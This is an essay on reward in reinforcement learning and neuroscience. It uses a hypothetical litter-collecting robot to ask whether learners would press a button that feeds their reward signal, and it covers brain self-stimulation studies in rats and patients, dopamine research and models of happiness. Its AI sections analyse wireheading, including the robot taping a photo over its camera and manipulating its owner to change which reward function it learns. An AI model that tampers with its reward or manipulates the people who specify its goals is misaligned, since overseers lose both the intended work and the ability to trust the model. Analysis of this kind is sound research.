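The figure of 60 steps depends on how the robot explores, even with the same button and rewards. If its estimates all start at 5 instead of 0, the robot doesn't need random choices. Trying each action once moves the estimate for binning to 4.6, for idling to 4.5 and for pressing to 5.5, so the robot finds the button and prefers it within three steps. Sutton and Barto describe such a learner as "disappointed" with its early rewards. Another method adds a bonus to the estimate of any action the robot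 has rarely tried and treats an untried action as the best available, so the robot again presses within three steps. A robot whose estimates start at 0 and that never explores will bin litter forever.

When an engineer disconnects the button, this learner does better than the one with preferences and no baseline. Each useless press lowers its estimate for pressing by a tenth, so an estimate that had reached 10 would fall below the estimate for binning after 22 presses. The robot's choices depend on a number that stands for expected reward, which is closer to what we would ordinarily call wanting reward. But the robot can find out that the button no longer works only by pressing it.

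In most tasks an action also changes the situation, and the learner then has to judge situations by what they lead to. The usual prediction error for this is

δ = R + γ × V(next situation) − V(current situation)

V is the value estimate for a situation, and γ is a discount rate between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. *Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026) gives the example of a mouse that hears a sound and then gets cheese worth 1. If the mouse had expected nothing, δ is 1 and the sound gains value. If the robot's button were at the end of a path, the same rule would spread the button's value back along the path, just as the tic-tac-toe program spread the value of wins back to opening positions.

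The two kinds of learner often work together. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, describes systems in which one component predicts reward, and a rise in its prediction reinforces the latest action just as a reward would. Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, argue that even methods that store only preferences are not "value-free", although they don't consult explicit values when they act. The gradient bandit rule, for example, uses the average of past rewards as its baseline, and that average is a crude forecast of the next reward.

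### What the convergence theorems assume

Mathematicians have proved that value estimates like these converge on the true values under certain conditions, and an agent that knows the true values can choose the best action. This result may seem to prove that a good enough learner must find the button.

One set of conditions concerns the step sizes. If αₙ is the step size for the nth reward from an action, Sutton and Barto give two requirements:

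α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + … = ∞

α₁² + α₂² + α₃² + … < ∞

The first requirement lets the learner escape a bad starting estimate. If the robot used steps of 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, which add up to about 0.11, its estimate for the button would get stuck at about 1.1, however many times it pressed and received 10. The second requirement makes the steps shrink enough for the estimate to settle down when rewards vary. Setting αₙ to 1/n, which averages all the rewards so far, meets both requirements. A constant step of 0.1 fails the second. Sutton and Barto say that step sizes that meet both requirements are common in theoretical work but rare in applications, partly because learning is often too slow and partly because a constant step copes better with a changing world.

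The theorems also assume that the learner keeps trying every action in every situation forever, which for the park robot includes pressing the button. A theorem that guarantees a reward-maximizing policy therefore assumes that the robot will sometimes wirehead during training, and it doesn't show whether a robot that has never pressed the button will start to. In a real park, endless exploration would also mean sometimes rolling into the pond, which designers have good reasons to prevent. Many designers also turn learning off before deploying a system, and after that a press can't strengthen anything.

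Another assumption is that the agent's description of its situation contains everything that matters for what happens next. Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup (2026) argue in *Cohering Reinforcement Learning* that this assumption allows people to present reinforcement learning purely as maximizing reward. A table of three actions satisfies it easily. But agents built on deep neural networks construct their own descriptions from what they observe, and these descriptions may never satisfy it. If the park robot's network can't distinguish the button from a rivet, it will learn a single estimate for touching either.

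None of this shows that trained robots are safe from their buttons. Exploration does happen, and one lucky press was enough in both examples.

### Planning for reward

A third kind of learner, a planner, uses a model that predicts what each action will lead to. In the park it picks the action with the highest expected reward:

expected reward = sum over possible rewards r of (probability of r after the action) × r

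If the model is right, it predicts a reward of 1 for binning, 0 for idling and 10 for pressing the button, so the robot presses the button on its first move. The robot doesn't have to press it by chance first, because the size of the reward now affects its choice before it has ever pressed the button.

Planning also lets the robot forgo immediate rewards to reach larger ones later. Suppose the button is on a distant wall, and each later reward counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before. Binning litter forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Walking for N steps without reward and then pressing the button forever is worth 100 × 0.9^N, which is larger if the walk takes no more than 21 steps. With a discount rate of 0, only the next reward would count, so the robot would never set off.

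If an engineer disconnects the button and the planner's model includes this fact, the planner stops pressing at once. Similarly, Adams and Dickinson's briefly trained rats pressed less for pellets that had become repellent. The planner is the only one of the three learners for which "it presses because that will bring reward" is a straightforward explanation. It also fits the remark in the 2020 paper *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* that hijacking the reward is "just the correct way for a reward maximizer to behave".

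However, the example assumes that the planner's model covers the button. A planner that has learned its model only from binning and idling has no data on presses, so it might predict that a press does nothing or predict something wildly wrong. It could also work out what the button does without pressing it, for instance from a wiring diagram. Unlike the other two learners, a well-informed planner may therefore predict the effect of a press correctly even if it was kept away from the button during training.

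The example also assumes that the planner scores its plans by the number that will arrive at the reward input. *Reward Function Design*, an online guide to the subject, says that a learned value function usually scores complex plans, instead of the true reward function. Training shapes the learned function to approximate the true one, but the two differ in unfamiliar situations. Suppose the park robot's learned value function gives high scores to scenes with litter in the bin. The robot could predict that pressing the button would send a 10, give that outcome a low score because it contains no binned litter, and walk past. It would then be a capable planner that learned from reward but doesn't pursue it, though its scores may change if it keeps learning and presses the button by accident.

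A value function trained on the same days in the park might instead have learned to score the predicted reading on the reward input, since that also fitted every day of training. The formulas don't determine which of the two the robot will learn. That depends on what the network learns most easily and what situations occur in training.

### Why the textbook puts reward outside the agent

Sutton and Barto treat anything the agent can't change arbitrarily as part of its environment, including a robot's motors and sensors or an animal's muscles. They also place the computation of reward outside the agent, even though it presumably happens inside the body, because it "defines the task facing the agent". The agent may still know exactly how the computation works. In their lecture slides, they say that a goal must be outside the agent's direct control and therefore outside the agent.

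The rule is sensible because if the robot could set R to any number, its best policy would be to set R as high as possible, whatever happened to the litter. Klopf's neuron had much the same problem, since it could have raised its excitation by changing its own weights.

Barto adds that the agent in these diagrams is only the component that learns from reward, not the whole animal or robot. The "critic" that issues the reward is another part of the same nervous system. In the park robot, then, the boundary between agent and critic might run between two circuit boards inside the same casing. The diagram shows reward coming in and actions going out, but it doesn't stop the robot's gripper from reaching the board that computes the reward.

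The formal theory allows for the button. Reward is a function of situations and actions, and "the button is down" can be one of the situations. Pressing is then an ordinary action that earns 10, and the best policy is to press. The button also counts as part of the environment under the textbook's test, which excludes only things the agent can change arbitrarily. The robot can make the button send a 10 but not an 11, so it doesn't have complete control over the reward, but it doesn't need complete control to wirehead.

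The button does break the link between the reward function and what the designers wanted. They wanted a function that gives reward for litter in the bin, but built one that gives reward for anything that puts a number on a particular wire. The two functions give the same reward as long as nobody presses the button, so the designers could watch the robot for months without noticing the mistake. Sutton and Barto write that agents can find unexpected ways to make their environments deliver reward, some of them undesirable or dangerous, and call this a longstanding challenge for any method based on optimization.

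Another option is to drop the special reward channel. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) defines reward as a function of what the agent has done and observed:

reward = r(history so far, action, new observation)

The function r represents the agent's preferences. (The paper also says that the agent "enjoys" each reward, so it keeps the language of hedonism even though its treatment has no place for a pleasure signal.) If r counts the litter that the robot's camera sees in the bin, a button that sends a 10 along some other wire earns the robot no reward. But the robot could tape a photograph of a full bin over its camera. The paper notes that the observation can also include a designated reward signal that r passes on unchanged, and then the button works as before. Basing reward on what the camera sees moves the problem to the robot's senses, which makes wireheading harder if the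 camera is harder to fool than the button is to press.

The boundary between agent and environment may be less clear in other ways too. At UMass Amherst's *First Philosophy and Reinforcement Learning Symposium* in May 2026, John Martin presented experiments in which agents needed less memory to learn a good policy when they could use marks in their surroundings, such as footprints in snow. In effect, part of the agent's memory was outside it. Modelers choose where to draw the boundary to suit their purpose, and a physical robot can affect things on both sides of it.

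### One quantity with two jobs

In the textbook, R is both the signal the agent learns from and the agent's target, and an engineer can stipulate that one number serves as both. At the same symposium, the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx asked what could serve as both in an animal or a person. A teaching signal has to be simple enough to be innate, but people seem to pursue much more complicated goals.

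De Font-Reaulx opposes two existing accounts of reward. Nativism identifies reward with innate signals set off by things such as food, sex and bodily harm. This fits reward's role in teaching well, but it implies that people pursue science and love only as a means to more of these signals. Psychological hedonism has long faced the same objection. Nativism also implies that the best possible life would be spent pressing a button that produces the signal. We tend to regard such behavior as a disorder, as with compulsive scrolling through bad news, and we can sometimes resist it when we stop to think.

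The other answer is the goal-based view, on which reward is achieving whatever a person has come to want for its own sake, such as proving a famous conjecture or seeing their children do well. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) takes a similar position, arguing that living creatures typically have no fixed, true reward function because what counts as reward depends on their current goal. De Font-Reaulx's main objection is that people have to acquire such goals somehow, presumably by learning, and on this view learning already needs a goal. Rigoli (2026), in *On the origin of the reward function*, explores conditioned reinforcement and social learning as possible sources. These may well explain how a person comes to value praise or money, but something must have been reinforcing at the start.

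A fixed reward function can also produce changing rewards. Barto describes an experiment in which rats trained while hungry ran more slowly as soon as researchers tested them well fed, before they could learn that food was now less rewarding. Barto accounts for this by including the animal's internal condition in the description of its situation, so that one fixed function can give a high reward for food when the animal is hungry and a low one when it is full. This works for hunger, but it's much harder to see what fixed function would cover someone who takes up mathematics at forty.

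Philosophers who define desire in terms of reward have a related disagreement. According to Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, Arpaly and Schroeder held that to desire something is for one's reward system to treat it as a reward when it comes. Pober instead holds that the system must predict that it will be rewarding. On the first theory, the park robot that learns value estimates seems to desire the button before it has ever pressed it, since a press would register as a reward. On Pober's theory, it starts to desire the button only after the first press has raised its estimate. Pober's theory seems to me to explain better why the robot presses, though neither theory requires the robot to feel anything. Aronowitz, in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that identifying our values with either reward or predicted reward is incomplete.

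### Reward as evidence

In De Font-Reaulx's own proposal, evidentialism, the agent learns from the reward signal, but its target is a hidden quantity called basic value, for which the signal is only evidence. De Font-Reaulx compares this to sight. Light from a distant tree produces a signal in the retina, and the brain uses it to judge how far away the tree is, so the judgment is about the tree rather than the retina. Similarly, tasting a donut produces a reward signal that raises our estimate of how good the donut is. Reading that it contains 600 calories can then lower the estimate without another bite.

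De Font-Reaulx's dissertation, *The Pursuit of Value*, places this in a broader theory that a rational agent doesn't decide how valuable an option is any more than it decides how heavy an object is. In another chapter, de Font-Reaulx argues that the common view identifying reward signals with pleasure is empirically implausible. If that is right, the teaching signal in animals is neither what they pursue nor the pleasure they feel.

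In the formal version, a parameter θ determines how much basic value each outcome has. The agent can't observe θ, but it gets observations whose probabilities depend on θ and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. It then chooses the option with the highest expected basic value.

Suppose the park robot thinks there is a 10 percent chance that pressing the button is truly worthwhile. It also believes that a worthwhile action produces a signal of 10 with probability 0.9, and a worthless one with probability 0.01. It presses and receives a 10. By Bayes' rule, the probability that pressing is worthwhile becomes

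(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.91

If the robot knows that the button is wired to send a 10 regardless of what pressing is worth, both probabilities for the signal are 1. The result is (0.1 × 1) / (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1), or 0.1, so the robot learns nothing from the press. This is why de Font-Reaulx concludes that a rational evidentialist agent doesn't wirehead. By wireheading, the agent would be producing misleading evidence about its own target, like someone who tries to lose weight by adjusting the scales.

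The protection comes entirely from what the robot knows about the wiring. De Font-Reaulx also shows that an agent can do without Bayes' rule and feed the signal into the ordinary prediction-error formula. For small, table-like problems, its estimates still converge on the true values if the signal is right on average about the basic value of each step. But the arithmetic is then the same as before, so the value learner in the park would raise its estimate for the button from 0 to 1.0 and start pressing, whether we call the 10 a reward or evidence. The condition for convergence fails at the button because the signal there is always wrong. De Font-Reaulx describes a similar failure, in which basic value depends on healthy eating but the signal responds to sugar.

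That case is close to real life. Sutton and Barto say we evolved a taste for certain foods because we can't directly sense how nutritious most food is, and they note that this taste can do harm in surroundings unlike those of our ancestors. On the evidential view, a sweet tooth is a bad instrument that was once fairly accurate. This seems to describe how people feel about it when they are trying to eat less sugar, but it doesn't explain as well why they so often fail. We don't try to straighten a stick in water once we know it only looks bent, but people who know that an app is built to hold their attention keep scrolling. An evidentialist can reply that the simple formula keeps updating regardless of what we believe on reflection. That seems plausible, but it means that much of our motivation works in the way that doesn't prevent wireheading.

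De Font-Reaulx answers two other objections. The first is that this is no longer reinforcement learning. De Font-Reaulx replies that the standard problem is a special case of the new one, in which the signal and the target coincide. The second is that basic value sounds mysterious, as if there had to be real value in the world for the mind to detect. De Font-Reaulx denies this and imagines Kurt, who does everything for the sake of holiness. We can explain Kurt's behavior without supposing that anything is holy. Basic value is whatever quantity plays the role in a mind that holiness plays in Kurt's, and it moves the agent in proportion to its size.

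The problem with the second reply is that if basic value is whatever plays the role, it might be the signal itself in some minds, and it would be rational for those minds to wirehead. De Font-Reaulx's objection to nativism also applies, at least in part, to evidentialism, because every motive still aims at one quantity, as in the reward hypothesis. Parents who are told that they love their children for the sake of expected basic value may not feel much better understood than parents who are told that they do so for the sake of pleasure.

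An agent that learns what its target is may also have a reason to tamper with the learning. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) shows that if an agent can influence which reward function it learns, it may make choices that are certain to be worse according to every candidate reward function. Suppose the park robot doesn't know whether its owner cares about litter or hedges. If it works normally all day, it will score 5 for litter and 10 for hedges, and the owner will then say that litter is what counts. If it spends part of the day persuading the owner to care about hedges, it will score 3 for litter and 8 for hedges, but hedges will count. An agent that maximizes its final score prefers 8 to 5, so it manipulates the owner, even though it does less of both jobs.

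Evidentialism blocks this move by keeping basic value fixed. Changing the owner's mind doesn't change what was worth doing, so a robot that understands this gains nothing by persuading the owner. But someone has to give the robot that understanding. De Font-Reaulx suggests that evolution has probably tuned human minds to interpret reward signals in ways that guide us toward what is good for us. A robot trained only on the signal has no such history. Before the first press, "binned litter is valuable" and "a high reading is valuable" predict the same data, so Bayes' rule will leave the robot favoring whichever one it favored at the start.

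## Brain stimulation, dopamine and human choices

Since the 1950s, researchers have given animals and a few people buttons that send current or light directly into the brain. Pressing the button delivers the stimulation without their having to eat food or finish any other task.

### Olds and Milner's rats

The psychologist James Olds had almost no experience of brain surgery when he arrived at McGill University, and Peter Milner, a graduate student, taught him to implant electrodes. They were aiming at the midbrain, but Olds's first electrode ended up well forward of it, according to *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain* (Norgren, 2015). The rat died before they could examine its brain, so they knew the position only from an X-ray.

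Olds gave a rat a short burst of current whenever it entered one corner of a large box, and it kept coming back. In *Pleasure Centers in the Brain* (Olds, 1970), he recalls that by the third burst it stayed there with "an excited and happy look", and that he was already convinced it had come back for more. He was more cautious in a 1956 passage reproduced on HedWeb's *James Olds*, where he writes that the rat eventually went elsewhere and fell asleep, and that he and Milner at first thought it was curious about the corner.

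They then needed a way to measure the effect. The laboratory had no Skinner box, so Milner built one, with a large lever that switched on the current. Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, tested rats with electrodes in different parts of the brain. According to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, each rat had three hours with a working lever and then 30 minutes with the current off. The score was the percentage of 30-second periods in which the rat pressed the lever at least once.

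Four rats with electrodes in the septal area, near the middle of the front of the brain, scored between 75 and 92 percent while the lever delivered current. A high score did not require fast pressing, since two presses a minute could earn 100 percent. One of these rats did press fast, averaging 742 presses an hour, and almost stopped when the current was off. Rats with electrodes at some other sites avoided the lever or showed no interest in it.

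*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) reported higher rates. Even without current, a rat in Olds's box pressed the pedal about 25 times in the first hour, because it stepped on the pedal whenever it looked out of the only opening. After that, it pressed about five times an hour at most. With current, it pressed at least 200 times in the first hour, and rats stimulated at one midbrain site reached 7,000 presses an hour. A rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus, a region that helps control hunger and other drives, pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again at the same rate.

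Later writers on AI had this kind of rat in mind, but not every electrode made a rat behave this way. A rat with a septal electrode pressed about 1,000 times in a daily one-hour session. When Olds left it with the pedal for 24 hours, it still pressed only about 1,000 times, so it seems to have become sated, as a rat does with food.

Some of Olds's colleagues doubted that the current was a reward. They suggested that it might simply excite the rat, which would then keep bumping into a large lever in a small box, or that each burst might leave something like an itch that only another burst could relieve. Olds answered both objections with a maze that had a stimulation pedal at the end. On four successive days, hungry rats took about 100, 50, 30 and 12 seconds on their first run of the day. A rat blundering about in excitement would not have learned the route, and any itch from the previous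 day's current should have worn off overnight.

The rats also stopped quickly when the current failed. In the 1956 account, a rat whose lever no longer delivered current pressed about seven more times and went to sleep, giving up far sooner than Skinner's hopping pigeon. One free burst of current started the rat pressing again. Deutsch and Howarth proposed that the current both rewards the last press and briefly creates a drive for the next one, and that the rat stops when this drive fades. This explains why a free burst restarted the pressing, but not why the maze rats ran fast after a day without current.

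### From reinforcement to "pleasure centers"

The 1954 paper has "positive reinforcement" in its title. Two years later, Olds described the work for the general public in an article that Scientific American titled *Pleasure Centers in the Brain*. Norgren, a student in Olds's laboratory in the 1960s, explains the change by writing that reinforcement was then synonymous with reward, and "reward meant pleasure".

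Skinner had spent years trying to keep these words apart, and he described the discovery more carefully. In a passage quoted in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record. Chapter 10* (2022), he wrote that the current "reinforced" the rat's responses, putting the word in quotation marks, and mentioned puzzling differences between this behavior and behavior reinforced with food.

Olds had a theoretical reason to bring pleasure back. Hull's followers held that reward is only the reduction of a drive, and they thought of a drive as massive stimulation of the nervous system. In an early experiment, Olds placed 76 electrodes at scattered points in rats' brains. Rats worked to get current at 36 of them, avoided it at 11, and did neither at the other 29. Added stimulation was therefore rewarding at almost half the sites, which should not happen if reward is always a fall in stimulation. Olds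 concluded that reward and punishment have separate mechanisms, and that this gave a physiological basis to the hedonistic theory that pleasure attracts and pain repels.

The result counts strongly against that version of drive reduction. It supports hedonism only if the current felt good, and Olds's evidence for that was the pressing. If the pressing is the only evidence of pleasure, explaining it by pleasure is circular, as in Postman's complaint about satisfaction. Angermeier and Neill write in *Biophysics of Intracranial Self-Stimulation*, a report on research from 1966 and 1967, that Gengerelli and colleagues called talk of pleasure centers "a conceptual maneuver which is not acceptable" in a physiological theory of learning.

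There was also evidence that the current did more than feel good. *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* (1962) found that every rat that ate when stimulated at certain sites also pressed a lever at a high rate for the same stimulation. Angermeier and Neill point out that if the current makes a rat eat by making it hungry, the rat is pressing a lever to make itself hungry.

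Their own rat approached the bar and ejaculated during stimulation, but in the same sessions it also squealed, defecated and backed away. Olds describes similar findings by Warren Roberts. With electrodes at some sites, a rat confined with the lever pressed it very fast, as if it wanted more, but ran out of the box as soon as it had an exit. Someone who saw only the number of presses in the closed box would have concluded that the rat was enjoying itself.

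### Rats that gave up food

The best-known claim about these rats is that they starve themselves. Olds gave hungry rats 45 minutes a day at a food pedal, just long enough for an adequate meal. When he added a pedal for brain stimulation, they almost stopped eating, and he wrote that they would have died if he hadn't intervened. Rats also crossed an electrified grid to reach the stimulation. In 1958 Olds estimated that their drive to do so was sometimes at least twice as strong as hunger after a day without food. By 1970 he was writing that they took four times as much shock as hungry rats would take for food.

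Researchers disagreed about why this happened. The current might make the rat feel full, leaving it no reason to eat. Or the rat might still be hungry but prefer the current. Rossi and Stutz (1978), in *The self-deprivation phenomenon*, tested these explanations by giving thirsty rats a choice between stimulation and water, and later giving them a choice between stimulation and food when they were hungry. Each rat had 30 minutes a day to earn all its water or food, and the two levers were on opposite walls.

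Of the 16 rats in the comparison, eight almost completely neglected both food and water, while the other eight kept pressing steadily for both. Rossi and Stutz had recorded when each rat stimulated itself, and they later played back the same pattern of current while only the food or water lever worked. The rats went on working for food and water. This showed that the current had not removed their hunger or thirst, and that the rats that neglected food had done so because they were busy pressing for stimulation.

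The two groups had electrodes in different parts of the brain. All eight rats that neglected food had electrodes in the medial forebrain bundle, a thick tract of nerve fibers, or in an area of the midbrain where its fibers converge. None of the others had an electrode in the bundle. The rats that neglected food had also pressed faster for stimulation before the choice tests, so Rossi and Stutz could not separate the effect of location from that of reward strength.

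Half is probably too high for rats with electrodes in general. Rossi and Stutz had implanted 22 rats and dropped six that didn't press enough for stimulation, so eight of 22 is a fairer count, and even that depends on where they aimed the electrodes. The short sessions also matter, because a rat with half an hour a day to eat loses a meal if it spends that time at the other lever. A rat with food in its cage all day might press for an hour and then eat. Olds's rat with a septal electrode slowed down on its own when it had 24 hours, though his rats with hypothalamic electrodes pressed until exhausted.

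### Patients with electrodes

People can report what electrical brain stimulation feels like. Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University, implanted electrodes in patients with severe psychiatric and neurological illnesses. His 1963 paper *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* described two patients who could stimulate themselves. Some of his work was unethical even by lenient standards. In 1972, for example, he and Charles Moan reported using stimulation to try to make a gay man heterosexual.

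One patient in the 1963 paper had narcolepsy, a disorder that makes people fall asleep suddenly. He mostly pressed a button connected to the septal area, and said that it felt like building up to an orgasm that never came. The current also kept him awake, which gave him a good reason to press the button whether or not it felt pleasant.

The other patient, who had epilepsy, described septal stimulation as good and sexual, but he most often pressed a button that stimulated his thalamus, even though it made him irritable and was not the one he found most pleasant. He said he was on the point of recalling a memory and kept pressing to bring it into focus.

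The gay man, known as patient B-19, pressed up to 1,500 times in a three-hour session and protested when the researchers took the device away. Moan and Heath wrote that he felt an almost overwhelming euphoria. Kent Berridge, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, has pointed out that their reports never quote him saying how nice the stimulation felt, only that he wanted to continue. That doesn't prove he felt little pleasure, since researchers don't write down everything a patient says, but the number of presses doesn't show how much pleasure he felt.

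*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy et al., 1986) describes a woman who had an electrode implanted in her thalamus to relieve chronic pain. She discovered that the current also produced erotic sensations. At her worst, she stimulated herself all day and neglected her hygiene and her family. She developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial, and she tampered with the device to get more current. The stimulation also made her anxious, and several times she begged her family to limit her access to the device, then demanded it back soon afterward.

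This is the closest human case to the rat in the cage, but it is a poor example of someone who has found what she values most, because she apparently both wanted the current and wanted not to have it. *How Happy Is Too Happy?* (Synofzik, Schlaepfer and Fins, 2012) describes a different outcome in a man who received deep brain stimulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety. When the doctors turned the current up, he said he felt overwhelmed by happiness and that it was perhaps too much, and he preferred a lower setting. He later asked for a little more, but accepted their refusal.

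Olds wrote in 1970 that reports from patients had "often been confused" but were repeatedly positive. That was a fair summary then, and there are still only a few detailed cases of people who could stimulate their own brains as often as they liked. All of them were ill, and many hoped the device would relieve pain or despair. These cases can show that compulsive self-stimulation is possible in people, but not how common it would be.

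### Wise's hypothesis and the difference between wanting and liking

By the 1970s researchers suspected that dopamine made brain stimulation rewarding. Drugs that block dopamine reduce pressing for stimulation, while cocaine and amphetamine, which many people take for pleasure, increase it. Roy Wise and colleagues (1978) gave the dopamine blocker pimozide to rats that had learned to press a lever for food. At first the rats pressed nearly as usual, so the drug had not simply made them unable to move. Over further sessions they pressed less and less, much as undrugged rats do when the food stops coming.

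Wise proposed that the drug took the pleasure out of the food, an idea that became known as the anhedonia hypothesis, after the medical term for an inability to feel pleasure. Like Olds, he was interpreting behavior in terms of pleasure. The experiment supports the more modest conclusion that food no longer maintained the habit of pressing under the drug.

Evidence from people also counted against the hypothesis. Brauer and de Wit (1997) gave healthy volunteers amphetamine after a high dose of pimozide, and the pimozide did not block the euphoria. That year Wise told the journal *Science* that he no longer believed the amount of pleasure a person feels is proportional to the amount of dopamine in the brain. He still argued that dopamine matters for reinforcement, for which the evidence is much better. *Using rodent data to elucidate dopaminergic mechanisms of ADHD* calls reinforcement the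 most established account of what dopamine does.

Berridge and Terry Robinson distinguished wanting from liking. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018) puts both words in quotation marks when they refer to processes that may be unconscious. "Wanting" is the pull that a reward or a sign of it exerts at a given moment. Berridge distinguishes this from ordinary desire, which involves a view about what would be good to have. "Wanting" and desire usually agree, but they can conflict, as they seem to have done in the woman who begged her family to take away her stimulator.

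Researchers judge "liking" in rats by the tongue movements described earlier, which persist when a drug blocks dopamine. Rats also gape at bitter liquids, and human babies make similar faces. In *What is the role of dopamine in reward?*, Berridge and Robinson (1998) used a toxin to destroy nearly all the dopamine in the relevant parts of rats' brains. The rats stopped eating and had to be fed by tube to keep them alive, but their facial reactions to sugar were normal. Conversely, Peciña and colleagues (2003) studied mutant mice with extra dopamine. These mice ran to a sweet reward more directly than ordinary mice, but they showed no more facial signs of "liking" when they got it.

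Berridge and Elliot Valenstein (1991) applied the face test to the kind of brain stimulation that had puzzled researchers in the 1960s. They gave rats sugar water while stimulating their brains with a current that made them eat. If the current made food taste better, the rats should have licked their lips more. They didn't, and if anything they showed more signs of disgust. The rats ate more without seeming to enjoy it more, which makes it less strange that a rat might press for a current that makes it eat.

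Other chemicals do affect "liking". *Addiction, Anhedonia, and Comorbid Mood Disorder* links the experience of pleasure to the brain's own opioids and cannabis-like substances. The introduction to Kringelbach and Berridge (2010), in *Pleasures of the Brain*, describes areas of about a cubic millimeter in rats' brains where researchers can raise or lower "liking" reactions, and says that damage to one region, the ventral pallidum, can abolish them. "Liking" therefore seems to have its own mechanisms in the brain.

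This evidence is weak because it relies on facial expressions, which don't prove that anyone is feeling anything. Rats that have lost most of their forebrain still react to tastes, and so do babies born without one. Berridge accepts this, which is why he uses the quotation marks. But the studies of people support the same conclusion. Berridge cites an experiment in which people addicted to cocaine worked for infusions of it, and chose them over salt water, at doses too low for them to feel any effect. Kringelbach and Berridge summarize research by Marco Leyton in which dopamine strongly affected people's sustained interest in rewards but barely affected how much pleasure they reported.

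### Dopamine as a prediction error

Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues recorded from single dopamine neurons in monkeys. When a thirsty monkey unexpectedly got a drop of juice, the neurons fired in a short burst. After the monkey had learned that a light came before the juice, they fired at the light and no longer reacted to the juice. If no juice followed the light, their firing dropped below its normal rate when the juice should have arrived.

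*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague, 1997) showed that this pattern closely matches the prediction error in reinforcement learning, the δ that spread value back along the park robot's path. The neurons had stopped responding to the juice although the monkey still got it and presumably still liked it, so their bursts can't represent the reward or the pleasure. They seem to represent how much better things are going than the monkey expected.

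The park robot's button supplied a reward, so the robot's estimate for pressing leveled off at 10. If a self-stimulation electrode triggers dopamine neurons directly, it may supply the error instead of the reward. David Redish (2004), in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, worked out what should happen if a drug does this. With the robot's step size of 0.1, an error of 10 on every press adds 1 to the estimate. Learning can't reduce this error, because the brain never subtracts what it expected. The estimate is 100 after 100 presses and 500 after 500, so it would eventually exceed the estimate for any ordinary meal.

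Redish's account would explain why some rats neglect food without enjoying the current particularly much. However, it also implies that cocaine always produces a positive error. If so, a rat that has learned that a tone comes before cocaine should also learn about a light that is later added to the tone. When Panlilio and colleagues (2007) ran a test of this kind, the first cue largely blocked learning about the second, as it does with food, so the rats had apparently come to expect the cocaine.

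Direct stimulation fits the theory better. Steinberg and colleagues (2013) repeated the two-cue test with sugar and used light to activate rats' dopamine neurons at the moment the expected sugar arrived. These rats did learn about the redundant cue, as though the sugar had surprised them. But an estimate that grows forever can't fully explain the effects of even direct stimulation, since half of Rossi and Stutz's rats kept eating and drinking.

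The prediction-error account is still the standard one, but it has competitors. In *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, Jeong and colleagues (2022) argued that dopamine instead marks events whose causes are worth learning, and that the animal then looks back for what came before them. In this theory too, dopamine helps an animal learn and doesn't measure enjoyment.

### Happiness and surprise

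If dopamine neurons signal surprise, then a surprising reward might also feel better than an expected one. Robb Rutledge and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, had 26 people choose repeatedly between a certain sum of money and a gamble. Every few choices, the participants rated how happy they were at that moment. The researchers then fitted the ratings with a formula that in simplified form is

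happiness = baseline + a × recent certain rewards + b × recent expected winnings + c × recent prediction errors

The constants a, b and c differ from person to person, and older events count for less. Someone who gambles on an even chance of £2 or nothing expects £1, so winning gives a prediction error of +1 and losing gives −1. The formula predicted happiness well, but a person's total earnings so far did not. The same pattern appeared in 18,420 people who played a version of the game on their phones.

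Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, later linked happiness more specifically to learning. In their task, people could improve future choices by learning from whether they won or lost, but not from the size of the reward. Their happiness followed surprise at whether they won, not surprise at the amount.

*A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Daswani and Leike, 2015) proposes defining an artificial agent's happiness as its prediction error. The park robot that learns value estimates would get a happiness of 10 from its first press, 9 from its second and 8.1 from its third. After 22 presses the figure would be below 1, although the reward would still be 10 each time. A robot that maximizes reward would stay at the button forever and, by this definition, end up neither happy nor unhappy. To maximize happiness,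 it would do better to look for pleasant surprises or find a way to keep its expectations low.

This is a definition, so we can't use it to determine whether the robot feels anything. It also leaves out part of what Rutledge's group found, because in their formula a guaranteed reward adds to happiness even though it is fully expected. But it shows that even someone who takes the comparison between machines and people seriously can treat reward and happiness as very different things. The hedonist's picture of a wireheading agent in permanent bliss depends on the two coinciding.

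### How many animals keep pressing

Olds's electrodes stimulated every kind of cell within about half a millimeter. Since the 2000s, researchers have been able to make only the dopamine neurons sensitive to light and activate them through an optical fiber, a method called optogenetics. In *Sufficiency of Mesolimbic Dopamine Neuron Stimulation for the Progression to Addiction* (2015), Vincent Pascoli, Christian Lüscher and their colleagues let mice activate their own dopamine neurons this way by pressing a lever. The mice learned quickly. When the researchers began to punish pressing with electric shocks to the feet, some mice stopped and others continued.

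Their 2018 study, *Stochastic synaptic plasticity underlying compulsion in a model of addiction*, examined how the two groups differed. About 60 percent of the mice kept pressing despite the shocks. In these mice, connections had strengthened from the orbitofrontal cortex, an area involved in weighing outcomes, to a deeper region called the dorsal striatum. When the researchers strengthened these connections in mice that had given up, those mice became compulsive too, and weakening them in compulsive mice had the opposite effect. All the mice had been able to trigger the same signal, so the signal alone did not determine whether a mouse became compulsive.

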